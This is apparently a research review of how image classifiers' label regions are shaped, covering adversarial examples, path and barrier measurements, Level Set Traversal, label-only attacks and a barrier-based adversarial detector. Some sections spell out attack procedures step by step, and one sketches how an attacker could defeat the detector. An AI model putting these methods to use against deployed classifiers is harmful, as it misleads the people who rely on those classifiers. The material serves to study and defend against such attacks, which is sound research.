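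The two kinds of pair also differ in what they show. A clean pair shows two golf balls, while an adversarial pair shows a golf ball and a revolver. Nine-tenths of the way to the altered revolver, the picture is nine-tenths revolver and one-tenth golf ball, with the adversarial change at nine-tenths strength. In a linear classifier, whose regions are convex, the tenth of a golf ball would always make up for the missing tenth of the change, but in GoogLeNet it generally does not. The loss for "golf ball" does not show which label replaces it, but "revolver" is the obvious candidate near that end.

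A useful control would be a second golf-ball photograph, changed by an equal amount to raise its golf-ball score. If the line to that image had no barrier, the barrier on the original line would come from the revolver in the picture rather than from the adversarial change itself. Vrabel and colleagues did not run this comparison.

They offer a speculative explanation, which they have not tested, for why the barriers between clean images are low. In the mathematical limit of a very wide network, the output for an image is roughly a weighted combination of the training images' labels, with more weight for the images most like it. A blend of two golf ball images presumably resembles those two images more than any others, so the output should still favour "golf ball". The same reasoning would predict a barrier for a blend of a golf ball and a revolver, because both labels would receive weight.

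### The same valley in a second network

Balasubramanian and colleagues had found much the same thing a year earlier with ResNet-50, another ImageNet network. They made targeted adversarial examples by lowering the loss for the target label within a fixed limit on the size of the change, then followed the straight line from each example to a clean image of the target label. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in that label was high at both ends and fell to nearly zero in between. On individual lines, confidence often dropped sharply and erratically.

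They took the median confidence at each position along the line, whereas Vrabel and colleagues took the lowest point of each line regardless of position. Dips at different positions can disappear from a position-by-position median, so a valley appears only if the dips are wide and common enough to overlap. At the bottom of the valley, at least half of the 1,000 lines have nearly zero confidence at the same position.

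Balasubramanian and colleagues do not give the size limit of their attack, and they did not measure lines between two clean images of the same label. The 5,000 clean pairs from GoogLeNet are the closest thing to a baseline. In a section heading, the researchers call standard adversarial attacks "disconnected", which is stronger than the evidence, since they claim in the text only that no straight line of high confidence leads to the target image.

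### A deep valley beside a nearly straight path

The barriers seem to conflict with the result of Fawzi and colleagues, whose paths were almost straight even though a third of them ended at adversarial examples. They report only one average for all three kinds of pair, an excess length of 0.01% over a straight line. Each kind had 1,000 pairs, and no path is shorter than a straight line, so the paths to adversarial examples could have averaged at most 0.03% excess length. That allows a sideways bend of about 1.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

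A difference between networks is unlikely to explain the conflict, since Fawzi and colleagues describe similar results for GoogLeNet, the network in which Vrabel and colleagues found the barriers. Vrabel and colleagues do not cite the earlier path search, so neither group addresses the conflict.

The two groups set different standards for a path. Fawzi and colleagues required only that the label remain the most probable one, while Vrabel and colleagues required the loss to stay below a threshold. A blend with a golf-ball probability of 0.4 and no other label above 0.3 would meet the first standard, but its loss is 0.92, over 900 times the threshold in the second. This difference could explain why the altered revolver needed several rounds of bypassing, since the secondary peaks may have been inside the golf-ball region all along. It cannot explain the main peaks, because at a probability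 of 0.0025 the line almost certainly fails the weaker standard too.

The attacks may also have differed in strength. Fawzi and colleagues do not say how far past the boundary their targeted perturbations went. If they used the smallest change that gives the target label, their adversarial examples sat right at the edge of the region. Vrabel and colleagues went well past the edge. Their penalty was only a tenth of the mean squared change in the input values, so lowering the loss from 0.69 to 0.01 would have outweighed the penalty for a mean squared change of up to 6.8. An adversarial example needs a far smaller change than that, so the optimisation could continue well past the boundary.

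But this difference seems likely to have the opposite effect. An example well inside the region should keep its label as the line moves towards the golf ball and the adversarial change starts to weaken, whereas an example at the edge could lose its label almost at once. The stronger attack should therefore have the lower barrier. Neither group varied the strength of its attack to test this, so it remains unknown whether attack strength explains the results.

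Most likely, the straight line leaves the region while a path very close to it stays inside. Both groups have an example of this. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* illustrates one with an adversarial pair, and the other is the golf ball and the revolver, where the bypass starts from a high peak and ends with a path of low loss.

Probability is a poor guide to distance, so a point with a golf-ball probability of 0.0025 may still be close to the golf-ball region. The clean revolver image has a golf-ball probability close to zero, yet it lies just outside the region. In a network that is easy to fool, we should expect the probability to drop sharply along the straight line even when a tiny detour is enough to stay inside the region.

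*MoCo-EA* (2026) reports a similar contrast between straight and curved paths, but its paths connect two adversarial perturbations. On ImageNet, when each perturbation had to work on two images at once, including pairs from different classes, straight-line blends of two perturbations often stopped fooling the network. Along optimised Bézier curves, smooth curves shaped by a few control points, the attack kept working almost everywhere. Each setting had only 25 cases, and none of the paths ended at a clean image, so the result supports the general point about straight lines but is not direct evidence about the revolver.

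No one has yet checked the explanation on a large set of pairs. Vrabel and colleagues report the barriers of 5,000 adversarial pairs but not whether the bypass succeeded on them. Fawzi and colleagues found paths for 1,000 such pairs and did not report the loss along the straight lines. Making both measurements on the same pairs would take little effort and would show whether the explanation holds for one network.

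### A detector built on the barrier

If lines to adversarial examples have high barriers and lines to clean images do not, a defender can use the barrier to tell the two kinds of image apart. Vrabel and colleagues keep one clean, low-loss photograph of each label as a template. When an image arrives, they record the loss along the line between it and the template for the label the network gives it. They append the network's scores for the image, and a nearest-neighbour classifier compares the result with the records of known clean and adversarial images.

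The test used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and an existing benchmark of five attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one step, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label. The basic iterative method repeats this in small steps, and projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point near the original image. DeepFool moves the image toward the nearest boundary, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector correctly classified as clean or adversarial. For each attack, it includes the best of the five rival detectors.

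| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier | CIFAR-10, best rival | CIFAR-100, barrier | CIFAR-100, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| Basic iterative | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

Vrabel and colleagues' detector beat its rivals in three of the four comparisons on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They say it does better on both attacks, but an older detector did better against DeepFool on CIFAR-100. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to them, since they trained one classifier for all five attacks, while the rivals had a separate one for each. Their detector also needs no access to the network's hidden layers, unlike the best rival.

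They attribute the pattern to how the attacks work. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner steer towards a particular wrong label, which produces a distinct barrier, while the other three attacks only push away from the correct label. This explanation fits the detector's poor result on the one-step attack, but it fits the results on the two iterative attacks less well. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught the basic iterative method more reliably than it caught DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, and other detectors did better on that method only because they were nearly perfect.

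All five attacks were untargeted, so the benchmark does not include targeted adversarial examples, for which the researchers had measured the barriers. The detector would also need to be more accurate for everyday use. If its errors in the Carlini–Wagner test were split evenly between clean and altered images, it would wrongly flag about 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

The benchmark's attackers did not know about the detector. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail against attackers who do, as most defences have. They did not test this because their current version is not differentiable, so nobody can directly compute how a small change to the image would alter the detector's output. This is also an obstacle for attackers, but probably a minor one. Balasubramanian and colleagues point to established techniques for approximating gradients through such steps.

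An attacker could also try to remove the barrier by lowering the loss for the wrong label at several points along the line to the template, as well as at the altered image. The blind-spot images of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which look like one class but get the same label as a clean image from another, suggest that this can work. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's confidence averaged 0.985 along the straight lines between such images and the clean images they started from. An attacker who knew the template and started from it might therefore leave almost no barrier for the detector to find. The change would be fairly large, since the blind-spot images differed from the pictures they resemble by about 18 grey levels at the most altered value, over twice the usual limit of 8. The defender could also keep the templates secret.

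## Walks from a clean image to a look-alike of another class

Balasubramanian and colleagues start from a clean photograph of a goose and gradually change it into a photograph of a Scottish terrier, accepting a change only if the network remains confident that the picture shows a goose. The accepted images form a path from the clean goose to a picture that people take for a terrier. An ordinary targeted attack instead starts from a photograph of a terrier and alters it until a network labels it "goose".

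The method is called Level Set Traversal because a level set is the set of inputs on which a function has one fixed value, here the network's confidence in "goose". In the paper, the terrier is the "target" because the walk heads towards it. In this report's terms, the terrier is the original image and "goose" is the target label.

### Sideways steps and small corrections

The walk relies on the gradient of the loss for "goose", the direction in pixel space in which that loss rises fastest. The loss changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the gradient with the direction of travel. A short move at right angles to the gradient therefore leaves the loss almost unchanged, and a path of constant loss must stay perpendicular to the gradient. This rules out only one direction, so a photograph with 150,528 pixel values still has 150,527 independent directions available.

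From the current image x, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute Δ = terrier − x, the move that would finish the change at once.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for "goose" at x.
3. Subtract from Δ the part that lies along g, which is (g·Δ/‖g‖²)g, and move by 1% of what is left.
4. Add a small correction against the gradient, which lowers the loss and so restores confidence. It changes no pixel value by more than 0.002, or half a grey level, and a running average smooths it from one step to the next.
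5. Check the confidence in "goose" at the new image. If it is more than 0.2 below the confidence at the clean goose, stop and return x. Otherwise carry on from the new image, for at most 400 steps.

In practice the confidence rarely fell that far, so most walks ran for all 400 steps.

Step 3 could remove most of the intended move in two dimensions, but it removes very little in 150,528 dimensions because a random direction typically has only about 0.26% of its length along any given line. If step 3 removed nothing, each step would close 1% of the remaining gap, and 100 steps would leave 37% of it. In a test on 500 images, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the typical difference per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so each figure is 37% of the one before. The walk therefore approaches the terrier about as fast as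 if it ignored the gradient and headed straight there.

The correction matters more. A perpendicular move keeps the loss constant only if it is infinitely short, so the loss drifts over a real step. Without the correction, the walks by Balasubramanian and colleagues ended at an average RMSE of 0.093 (24 grey levels) from the imitated picture, compared with 0.008 (2 grey levels) with it. A correction a tenth as large worked nearly as well.

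The network's confidence is checked only at the end of each step, so a walk could have jumped over a gap in the goose region, but only if the gap was narrower than the step. The distances above imply that a typical pixel starts about 98 grey levels from its value at the destination, so the first step changes it by about one grey level and later steps change it by less.

### The same picture seen from the terrier's side

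The walk starts at a clean image of a goose and ends at a picture that looks like the terrier. A standard ResNet-50 labels this final picture "goose" with very high confidence, so it is a targeted adversarial example of the terrier. The walk reaches it without leaving the goose region.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already set out this equivalence. Let x* be the altered picture, x₁ the terrier and x₂ the goose:

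- x* = x₁ + r₁, where a person gives x* and x₁ the same label but the network does not;
- x* = x₂ + r₂, where the network gives x* and x₂ the same label but a person does not.

The two descriptions differ only in their reference image. Relative to x₁, the network is too sensitive because it reacts to a change that means nothing to a person, while relative to x₂ it is too invariant because it ignores a change from one animal to another. The equivalence holds for changes of any size, so x* is an adversarial example in the usual sense only if r₁ is small enough.

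Balasubramanian and colleagues measured r₁ for about 1,000 clean ImageNet images, each with five randomly chosen images of other classes to imitate. For the standard ResNet-50, the average RMSE was 0.008 and the average largest change was 0.046, or about 12 grey levels. That largest change is over the usual limit of 8 and three times the limit of 4 common in robust training on ImageNet. However, a typical value changes by only 2 grey levels, while an attacker with a limit of 8 may change every value by 8.

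Much of this difference is probably a faint remnant of the goose. After 400 steps that each close 1% of the remaining gap between the two photographs, 1.8% of the original gap should be left, which is an RMSE of about 0.007. Steps of 5% would remove the remnant, and with them the measured RMSE fell to 0.004, or one grey level. The largest change was still about 10 grey levels, so a few strongly altered values put these blind-spot images slightly outside the strictest definition of an adversarial example.

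### Straight lines, triangles and a star

The walk has hundreds of small bends, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a straight line from the clean image to the blind-spot image could usually replace it. Average confidence along these lines was 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the clean images. This average could hide a short gap, since a line with zero confidence over 3% of its length could still average 0.96. The median confidence at each position was close to 1, so most lines don't share a wide gap, but individual lines could still have narrow ones.

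The confidence collapses if the same line continues even slightly past the blind-spot image. The high-confidence part of the goose region therefore extends towards the terrier and ends just short of it.

To measure how wide these extensions are, the researchers took triangles with a clean image at one corner and two of its blind-spot images at the others, such as the goose, the altered terrier and an altered meerkat. They tested 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. The average confidence in the clean image's label was 0.56, but few points were near that value. About half were within 0.1 of the clean image's confidence, and the averages imply that the points more than 0.3 below it had a mean confidence under 0.2. A typical triangle is thus split between a part where the network's confidence in the clean image's label is very high and a part where it is low.

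A convex set would contain the whole triangle, so the confidence set is not convex. It looks more like a star, with the clean goose at the centre and a limb pointing at each imitated picture. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a "star-like" substructure and suggest that it may have as many limbs as there are images in all other classes, though this extrapolates from about five limbs per clean image.

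If the straight lines stay inside the region, they form a star-shaped substructure, because any collection of segments that share an endpoint is star-shaped. For the whole region to be star-shaped, its centre would also need a straight path within the region to every other clean goose image and every ordinary adversarial example labelled "goose". The clean images in these experiments are poor candidates for such a centre, because confidence falls to nearly zero on the typical line from a clean image to a standard targeted example of its label. Some other point might still serve as a centre, and the triangles cannot rule this out. That would require a different kind of search.

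### Two altered terriers

The network labels both the blind-spot image and the standard attack's image "goose", though both look like the same terrier photograph. If the standard attack keeps within 8 grey levels, the two images differ by at most about 20 grey levels at any pixel value, but only the blind-spot image has a straight high-confidence line to the clean goose.

The difference probably comes from how each change arose. A point that is a fraction t of the way from the goose to an altered terrier is

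(1 − t)·goose + t·terrier + t·r,

where r is the alteration. The line stays in the region only if t·r is enough to secure the label "goose" for every blend of the two photographs. A standard attack computes r at or near the terrier, where t = 1, and nothing in it depends on the blends. Level Set Traversal accumulates its corrections while the picture is itself passing through these blends, so the final r has raised the "goose" score at every stage.

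This reasoning goes somewhat beyond what Balasubramanian and colleagues claim. They credit the running average in step 4, which removes corrections that would push a pixel up at one step and down at the next. They also give a geometric argument. The score has a single gradient on each piece of the input space where the network is linear. If a line crosses n pieces, a direction perpendicular to all n gradients does not change the score on any of them. Such directions typically fill a space of at least d − n dimensions, where d is the number of pixel values. With d = 150,528, this space has many dimensions unless the line crosses a very large number of pieces. The argument makes long straight lines of constant confidence plausible, but it does not guarantee that one ends near a given terrier image.

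The standard example need not be isolated, because Fawzi and colleagues and Vrabel and colleagues found bent paths to such examples. A simple further test would be to check whether the short straight line between the two altered terriers stays in the goose region. If it did, two straight segments would connect the standard example to the clean goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report this measurement.

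### Networks trained to resist small changes

Step 4 makes the same kind of move as a targeted attack, so it faces the same objection as the path searches, that the walk may succeed only because the network is so easy to fool. Balasubramanian and colleagues' study partly tests this objection because they also ran the walk on adversarially trained networks. They used ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, each in a standard version and a version trained against changes of up to 4 grey levels. Distances in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

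| Network | RMSE to imitated image | Largest change | Confidence at clean image | Average on straight lines | Average over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

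The walks also worked on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its blind-spot images look like the imitated class, sometimes with faint traces of the starting picture, and the network's average confidence is higher along the straight lines to them than on the clean images. This is presumably because the corrections keep pushing confidence up. So even a network trained to resist tiny changes can have a connected goose region that extends as far as pictures of terriers.

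These blind-spot images, however, are changed too much to count as small-change adversarial examples. The largest change averages 0.746, or 190 grey levels, which is nearly 50 times the training limit. Given the RMSE of 0.029, only a couple of hundred of the 150,528 values can have changed that much, but even the typical change of 7 grey levels is over the limit of 4. The walk connects clean geese to strongly altered terriers in this network, but does not reach the slightly altered ones that still fool it. The distances may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same settings for every network and noticed that robust networks need more steps to get close.

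They conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse, mainly because the triangle average for ResNet-50 rises from 0.56 to 0.83. But the robust network's blind-spot images are also farther from the pictures they imitate, which could also explain the rise, since a high average is easier to reach when the triangle's corners are less extreme. The standard ResNet-50's own triangle average was 0.91 when its walks stopped after 100 steps.

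The intermediate stops help separate the two explanations. The standard network averaged 0.61 over its triangles at an RMSE of 0.019, and 0.70 at 0.052. If distance were the only difference, we would expect the robust network to average roughly 0.65 at its RMSE of 0.029, but it averaged 0.83. So the high-confidence region around a clean image seems broader in the robust ResNet-50.

The evidence from the other networks is weaker. The triangle average for DeiT-S fell after adversarial training, but so did its confidence at the clean images. On CIFAR-10, three robust networks averaged between 0.79 and 0.89 over their triangles, against 0.86 for a standard one. Confidence at almost every point in the robust networks' triangles was within 0.1 of that at the clean image. But their blind-spot images were at least five times as far from the imitated pictures as the standard network's were, so it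 is hard to know how much of this to attribute to the training.

### Invariance to what a picture shows

Jacobsen and colleagues had found look-alikes of this kind in 2018 without following a path from a clean image. They built an image network in which every layer is invertible, so the final layer has as many numbers as the image and determines it exactly. The first 1,000 of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet labels, and only these scores determine the network's classification. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

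The new image looked like the second one, although the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was not unusually high, at 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient-based version of the attack produced similar images for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, so the effect does not depend on invertibility. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right label but not for using all the evidence in the picture.

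The invertible network's design guarantees a continuous path of images from the clean goose to the terrier look-alike, with the goose's 1,000 scores unchanged along it. The path keeps those scores fixed and gradually changes the remaining numbers from the goose's values to the terrier's. Because the network's inverse is continuous, the corresponding images also change continuously.

The same reasoning shows that each of this network's label regions is connected. Two inputs with the same label have final-layer outputs in the same convex set, so the straight segment between the outputs stays in that set. The inverse maps every point on the segment to an image, which gives a curve between the two inputs, provided that pixel values may go outside the range an image file can store. The latent-space experiment of Gu and Borovykh lacked this mapping back to images.

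A classifier can be both strongly invariant and resistant to small changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, and its one label region is the whole space. A less trivial example is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above one half. This step removes most small changes, but it also removes a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, as long as the stroke stays below the threshold.

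Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose the smallest change that alters what a picture shows has size ε*. A network that keeps its label under all changes up to some size above ε* must sometimes keep it when the content has changed. A network that keeps its label only under smaller changes may still switch labels after a larger change that leaves the content the same. A single distance limit would avoid both errors only if pictures of the same thing were always closer together than pictures of different things. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

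They tested the argument on MNIST with a network that provably keeps the correct label for at least 87% of test digits when every pixel value changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the researchers automatically altered 100 digits to resemble digits of another class, and one researcher edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labeled the results. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automatic examples and only 12% of the hand-edited ones.

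A guarantee of this kind shows more about the label region than any walk can. The images within 0.4 of a clean 3 form a box in pixel space, which is convex. If the guarantee covers that 3, the whole box is in the region for "3", including the straight line from the clean 3 to any altered version in the box that people read as a 5. A walk checks only sampled points and could miss a gap, but the guarantee covers every point on the line. The altered digit may not be close to any clean 5, however, so it is not necessarily an adversarial example in the sense of a small change to a clean 5.

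Tramèr and colleagues also compared networks on the altered digits that had changed people's labels. At a limit of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically generated digits, and an adversarially trained network on 16%. The larger the changes a network was trained against, the less it agreed with people. This fits the broader triangles of the robust ResNet-50, but MNIST is an unusually favourable case. They chose it because no other image collection had networks that resist such large changes.

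### Walks that use only the label

Some attackers can send pictures to a classifier and read the label it returns, but cannot see its scores or gradients. A common strategy in that situation is to start inside the target label's region and stay there. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), introduced a method of this kind called the Boundary Attack. In their example, it starts from a clean photograph of a dalmatian and heads for a photograph of a tiger cat:

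1. Make a small random move that keeps the distance to the cat the same.
2. If the network still says "dalmatian", take a small step towards the cat.
3. If the network still says "dalmatian", keep the new picture. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

After about 10,000 queries, the picture looked like a cat with no trace of a dalmatian, and the network still labelled it "dalmatian".

The method never computes a repair, so the walk depends less directly on adversarial perturbations than the path searches and Level Set Traversal do. But it does try many random moves and select the ones that happen to preserve the label.

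To judge how strong their attack was, Brendel and colleagues compared the result with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, starts from the original image and may end anywhere in the target label's region. The comparison also bears on whether that region is connected. If it had a main piece that holds the clean images, plus many isolated pockets close to images of other classes, an attack that can use the pockets should end much closer to the original than one that has to stay in the main piece. The table gives the typical change per pixel value for the median image, converted to grey levels.

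| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, free to end anywhere | 17.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack, from a clean image of the target label | 20.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The walk ended only 5% to 32% farther away than the stronger attack did. If it never jumped between pieces of the label region, the piece containing a clean dalmatian comes nearly as close to a typical cat photograph as any dalmatian-labelled picture the stronger attack found. Isolated pockets may still exist, but they aren't needed to explain why adversarial examples are so close.

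The condition about jumps is necessary because the Boundary Attack tests each new picture but not the segment leading to it, so a step could cross a narrow strip with another label. The attack makes this less likely by adjusting the size of its random moves so that about half of them keep the label, as one would expect if the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. When the boundary is flat, a segment between two points on the same side stays on that side. This is a reason to expect few jumps, but the segments would still need to be checked.

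In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) draw a line from the original image to a clean image with the target label. They look for the point on that line closest to the original that still has the target label. The method then estimates the direction of the boundary there from the labels of slightly perturbed copies, moves a little way into the target region, and searches along a new line from the original. It repeats these steps, moving the point along the boundary, until no nearby boundary point is closer to the original.

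The first jump, from the clean image to the boundary, can cover much of the distance between the two photographs, and the line between them may pass through other labels. All later points could then be in a different piece from the clean image. In one test, Liu and colleagues made look-alikes of a school bus image that received the labels "French loaf", "golden retriever" and "sunflower", starting from three photographs for each label. After about 100,000 queries, all nine attempts were within 4 to 8 grey levels of the bus at a typical pixel value. We would expect this result if each label had one region that reaches close to the bus, but it does not show that the three starting photographs for a label are in the same piece.

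Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, take larger steps at the start. To turn a clean bee-eater into a spoonbill, they first change the smooth parts of the picture and leave the bee-eater's outlines mostly intact, because networks rely heavily on edges. They then change small patches. In this example, the first 15 queries removed about 20% of the distance to the spoonbill. Across 1,000 pairs of images and four networks, removing 60% took an average of 251 queries.

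They describe the region as wide near the clean bee-eater, where large moves towards the spoonbill keep the label, and narrow close to the spoonbill, where few moves do. There they switch to an attack that follows the boundary. This shape agrees with the limbs found by Level Set Traversal, which end just short of the imitated picture. It fits less well with the paper's opening remark that the regions for particular target labels are usually "narrower and more isolated", because the attack moves through such a region from a clean image.

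Swaminathan and Akgün also test only the new picture after each move. In the bee-eater example, each first-stage query covered on average over 1% of the total distance, more than a hundred times the spacing Fawzi and colleagues used to check their paths. Testing the pictures in between would be expensive for an attacker who pays for each query, but a researcher with a copy of the network could record the accepted pictures from any of these attacks and test the segments between them afterwards.

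## Whether loops inside a region can be filled

A path inside the golf-ball region shows that the images at its ends are in the same piece of that region, but not whether that piece has a hole through it. Suppose two searches find different paths from a clean golf-ball image to the altered revolver image, and a column of images with some other label runs between the paths. One path cannot slide onto the other without crossing the column, just as a string tied down at both ends cannot slide from one side of an endlessly tall post to the other.

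Two routes between the same two images form a closed loop. The loop surrounds a hole if no continuous surface can be stretched across it without leaving the region. If such a surface exists, it contains a family of paths between the two routes. The region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every loop in it can be filled this way.

To block the surface, an obstacle has to extend through all but two of the dimensions, like the flat subspace described earlier. Otherwise the surface can bend around it. Swaminathan and Akgün looked for such obstacles in deep image classifiers and, as far as they know, were the first to do so.

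### Four photographs and a mesh

Their procedure starts from four clean images to which the network gives the same label:

1. Join the four images in a ring with four paths, using the midpoint search of Fawzi and colleagues. These paths then stay fixed.
2. Fill the ring with blends of the four corner images. At position (u, v) in a unit square, the blend is (1 − u)(1 − v)·x₀₀ + u(1 − v)·x₁₀ + (1 − u)v·x₀₁ + uv·x₁₁.
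3. Check the labels on a grid of points across this surface. If they are all right, accept it.
4. Otherwise cut the surface into four patches. Each new corner starts as the average of the old corners around it. If the network gives it another label, move it by a small targeted change until it has the right one. New points on the outer ring come from the fixed paths instead.
5. Treat each patch in the same way. Once a patch is at most half a grey level across, accept it if its four corners have the right label, without checking inside.
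6. Stop after 14 rounds of cutting. If any patch is still waiting, the loop counts as unresolved.

The grid in step 3 is fairly dense. If the corner images are up to 90 grey levels apart, the first check covers 257 × 257 points, or 66,049 blends, and neighbouring blends along an edge are at most 0.35 of a grey level apart. Fawzi and colleagues spaced their checks about 40 times more closely, but they only had to cover a line.

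Distances here are root-mean-square averages over all the pixel values, weighted by colour channel, so a distance of one means a change of about one grey level at a typical value. An image file can record changes smaller than the threshold of half a grey level, because the threshold applies to the average rather than to each value. In a photograph with 150,528 values, one value could change by about 190 grey levels while the average stayed under the threshold. The threshold is also large by the standards of adversarial examples, since the Carlini–Wagner attack on VGG-19 needed a typical change of only 0.6 grey levels.

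### Six thousand loops

Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet networks with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. The procedure filled all 6,000 loops.

| Network | Loops filled | Filled without cutting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
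| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

No loop needed more than 10 of the 14 permitted rounds. A few loops needed far more patches than the rest, which raised the averages a great deal; the median for Swin-T was only about 360 patches.

The third column also shows that most of these regions are not convex. A convex region would contain every blend on the first surface, so each loop that needed cutting comes from a non-convex region. Each label contributed one loop, so at least 585 of the 1,000 regions in Swin-T and 935 in DenseNet-121 are not convex. The remaining loops passed at once, but each tested only one surface, so their regions could also be non-convex.

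The three newest networks (ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin) were the easiest to fill. Swaminathan and Akgün don't attribute this to the networks' design, and their caution is justified because each network had its own corner images. The order in which the paths visit the corners can also greatly affect how many patches are needed. Four images can form a ring in three different orders, and Swaminathan and Akgün tried the two remaining orders for 200 labels in ConvNeXt and 200 in Swin. All 800 extra loops could be filled. For the median label, the order that needed the most patches used 1.9 times as many as the order that needed the fewest, but for a tenth of the labels the ratio was above 1,300 in ConvNeXt and above 600 in Swin.

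### A region with a known hole

A perfect score could mean that the procedure would accept anything, so Swaminathan and Akgün ran it on an artificial classifier whose target region has a hole by construction. Each input has 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, but only two of them affect the label. The classifier assigns the target label if the point given by those two numbers lies in a flat ring. The hole in the ring extends through the other 3,070 dimensions, so no surface that fills a loop around the hole can avoid it.

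One test loop went around the hole. Another stayed in one sector of the ring, and the procedure accepted it without cutting at every hole size. The results for the loop around the hole, with radii in grey levels, were:

| Radius of the hole | Outcome | Patches left after 14 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Unresolved | 14,732 |
| 4 | Unresolved | 1,456 |
| 1 | Unresolved | 96 |
| 0.5 | Unresolved | 24 |
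| 0.25 | Accepted, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.1 | Accepted, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.05 | Accepted, hole missed | 0 |

The procedure detected the hole when its radius was at least 0.5 grey levels, the size threshold for patches, and missed it when the radius was 0.25 or less. Cutting normally halves the size of a patch, so a patch 90 grey levels across shrinks below the threshold in eight rounds. A patch that surrounds the hole cannot keep shrinking, because its corners must all stay outside the hole. Two of the corners must be at least √3 times the radius apart, so the patch can shrink below the threshold only if the radius is less than 0.5/√3, or about 0.29 grey levels. The path search between two separate balls stalls for much the same reason.

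Swaminathan and Akgün point out that the exact limit applies only to this region and this loop. The control also exposed a problem in their software, which recorded the loop around the largest hole as a success because it had produced a mesh. They therefore count a loop as filled only if no patch remains when the rounds run out. No patch remained for any of the 6,000 ImageNet loops.

### Trained and untrained networks

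The procedure also left many loops unresolved in real, untrained networks. Swaminathan and Akgün trained a small convolutional network twice on CIFAR-100, from different random starting weights, and reached about 68% accuracy each time. They tested ten loops per label in each trained network, 2,000 in all, and filled every one.

Untrained networks give nearly every image the same label, and one gave a single label to all 10,000 test images. To allow a comparison, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over the test images before choosing the highest score. This spread the images over more labels, and 77 labels in one network and 75 in the other had enough images for loops. The filling procedure filled 877 of 1,520 loops, or 58%, and the other 643 still had unfinished patches after 14 rounds.

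On average, about 82% of the points on the first surface had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones. The trained networks' regions were much easier to fill, but the subtraction also changes the regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. An unresolved loop doesn't prove that there is a hole, because the region might be too intricate for 14 rounds to be enough.

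The researchers also did not find a stage of training at which loops become fillable. They tested the networks after 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes through the training images, and the number of patches neither rose nor fell steadily. The 2,000 loops in the trained networks are weaker evidence than 2,000 independent loops would be, because the ten loops for each label share six images.

### Labels between the samples

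When a patch is accepted because it is small, only its four corners have been checked. To test the interiors, Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two finished Swin-T surfaces on a grid of 65 × 65 points. One surface had 364 patches, about the median for that network, and all 4,225 points had the right label. The other had 14,161 patches, and six points had the wrong label, all of them inside patches accepted for their size.

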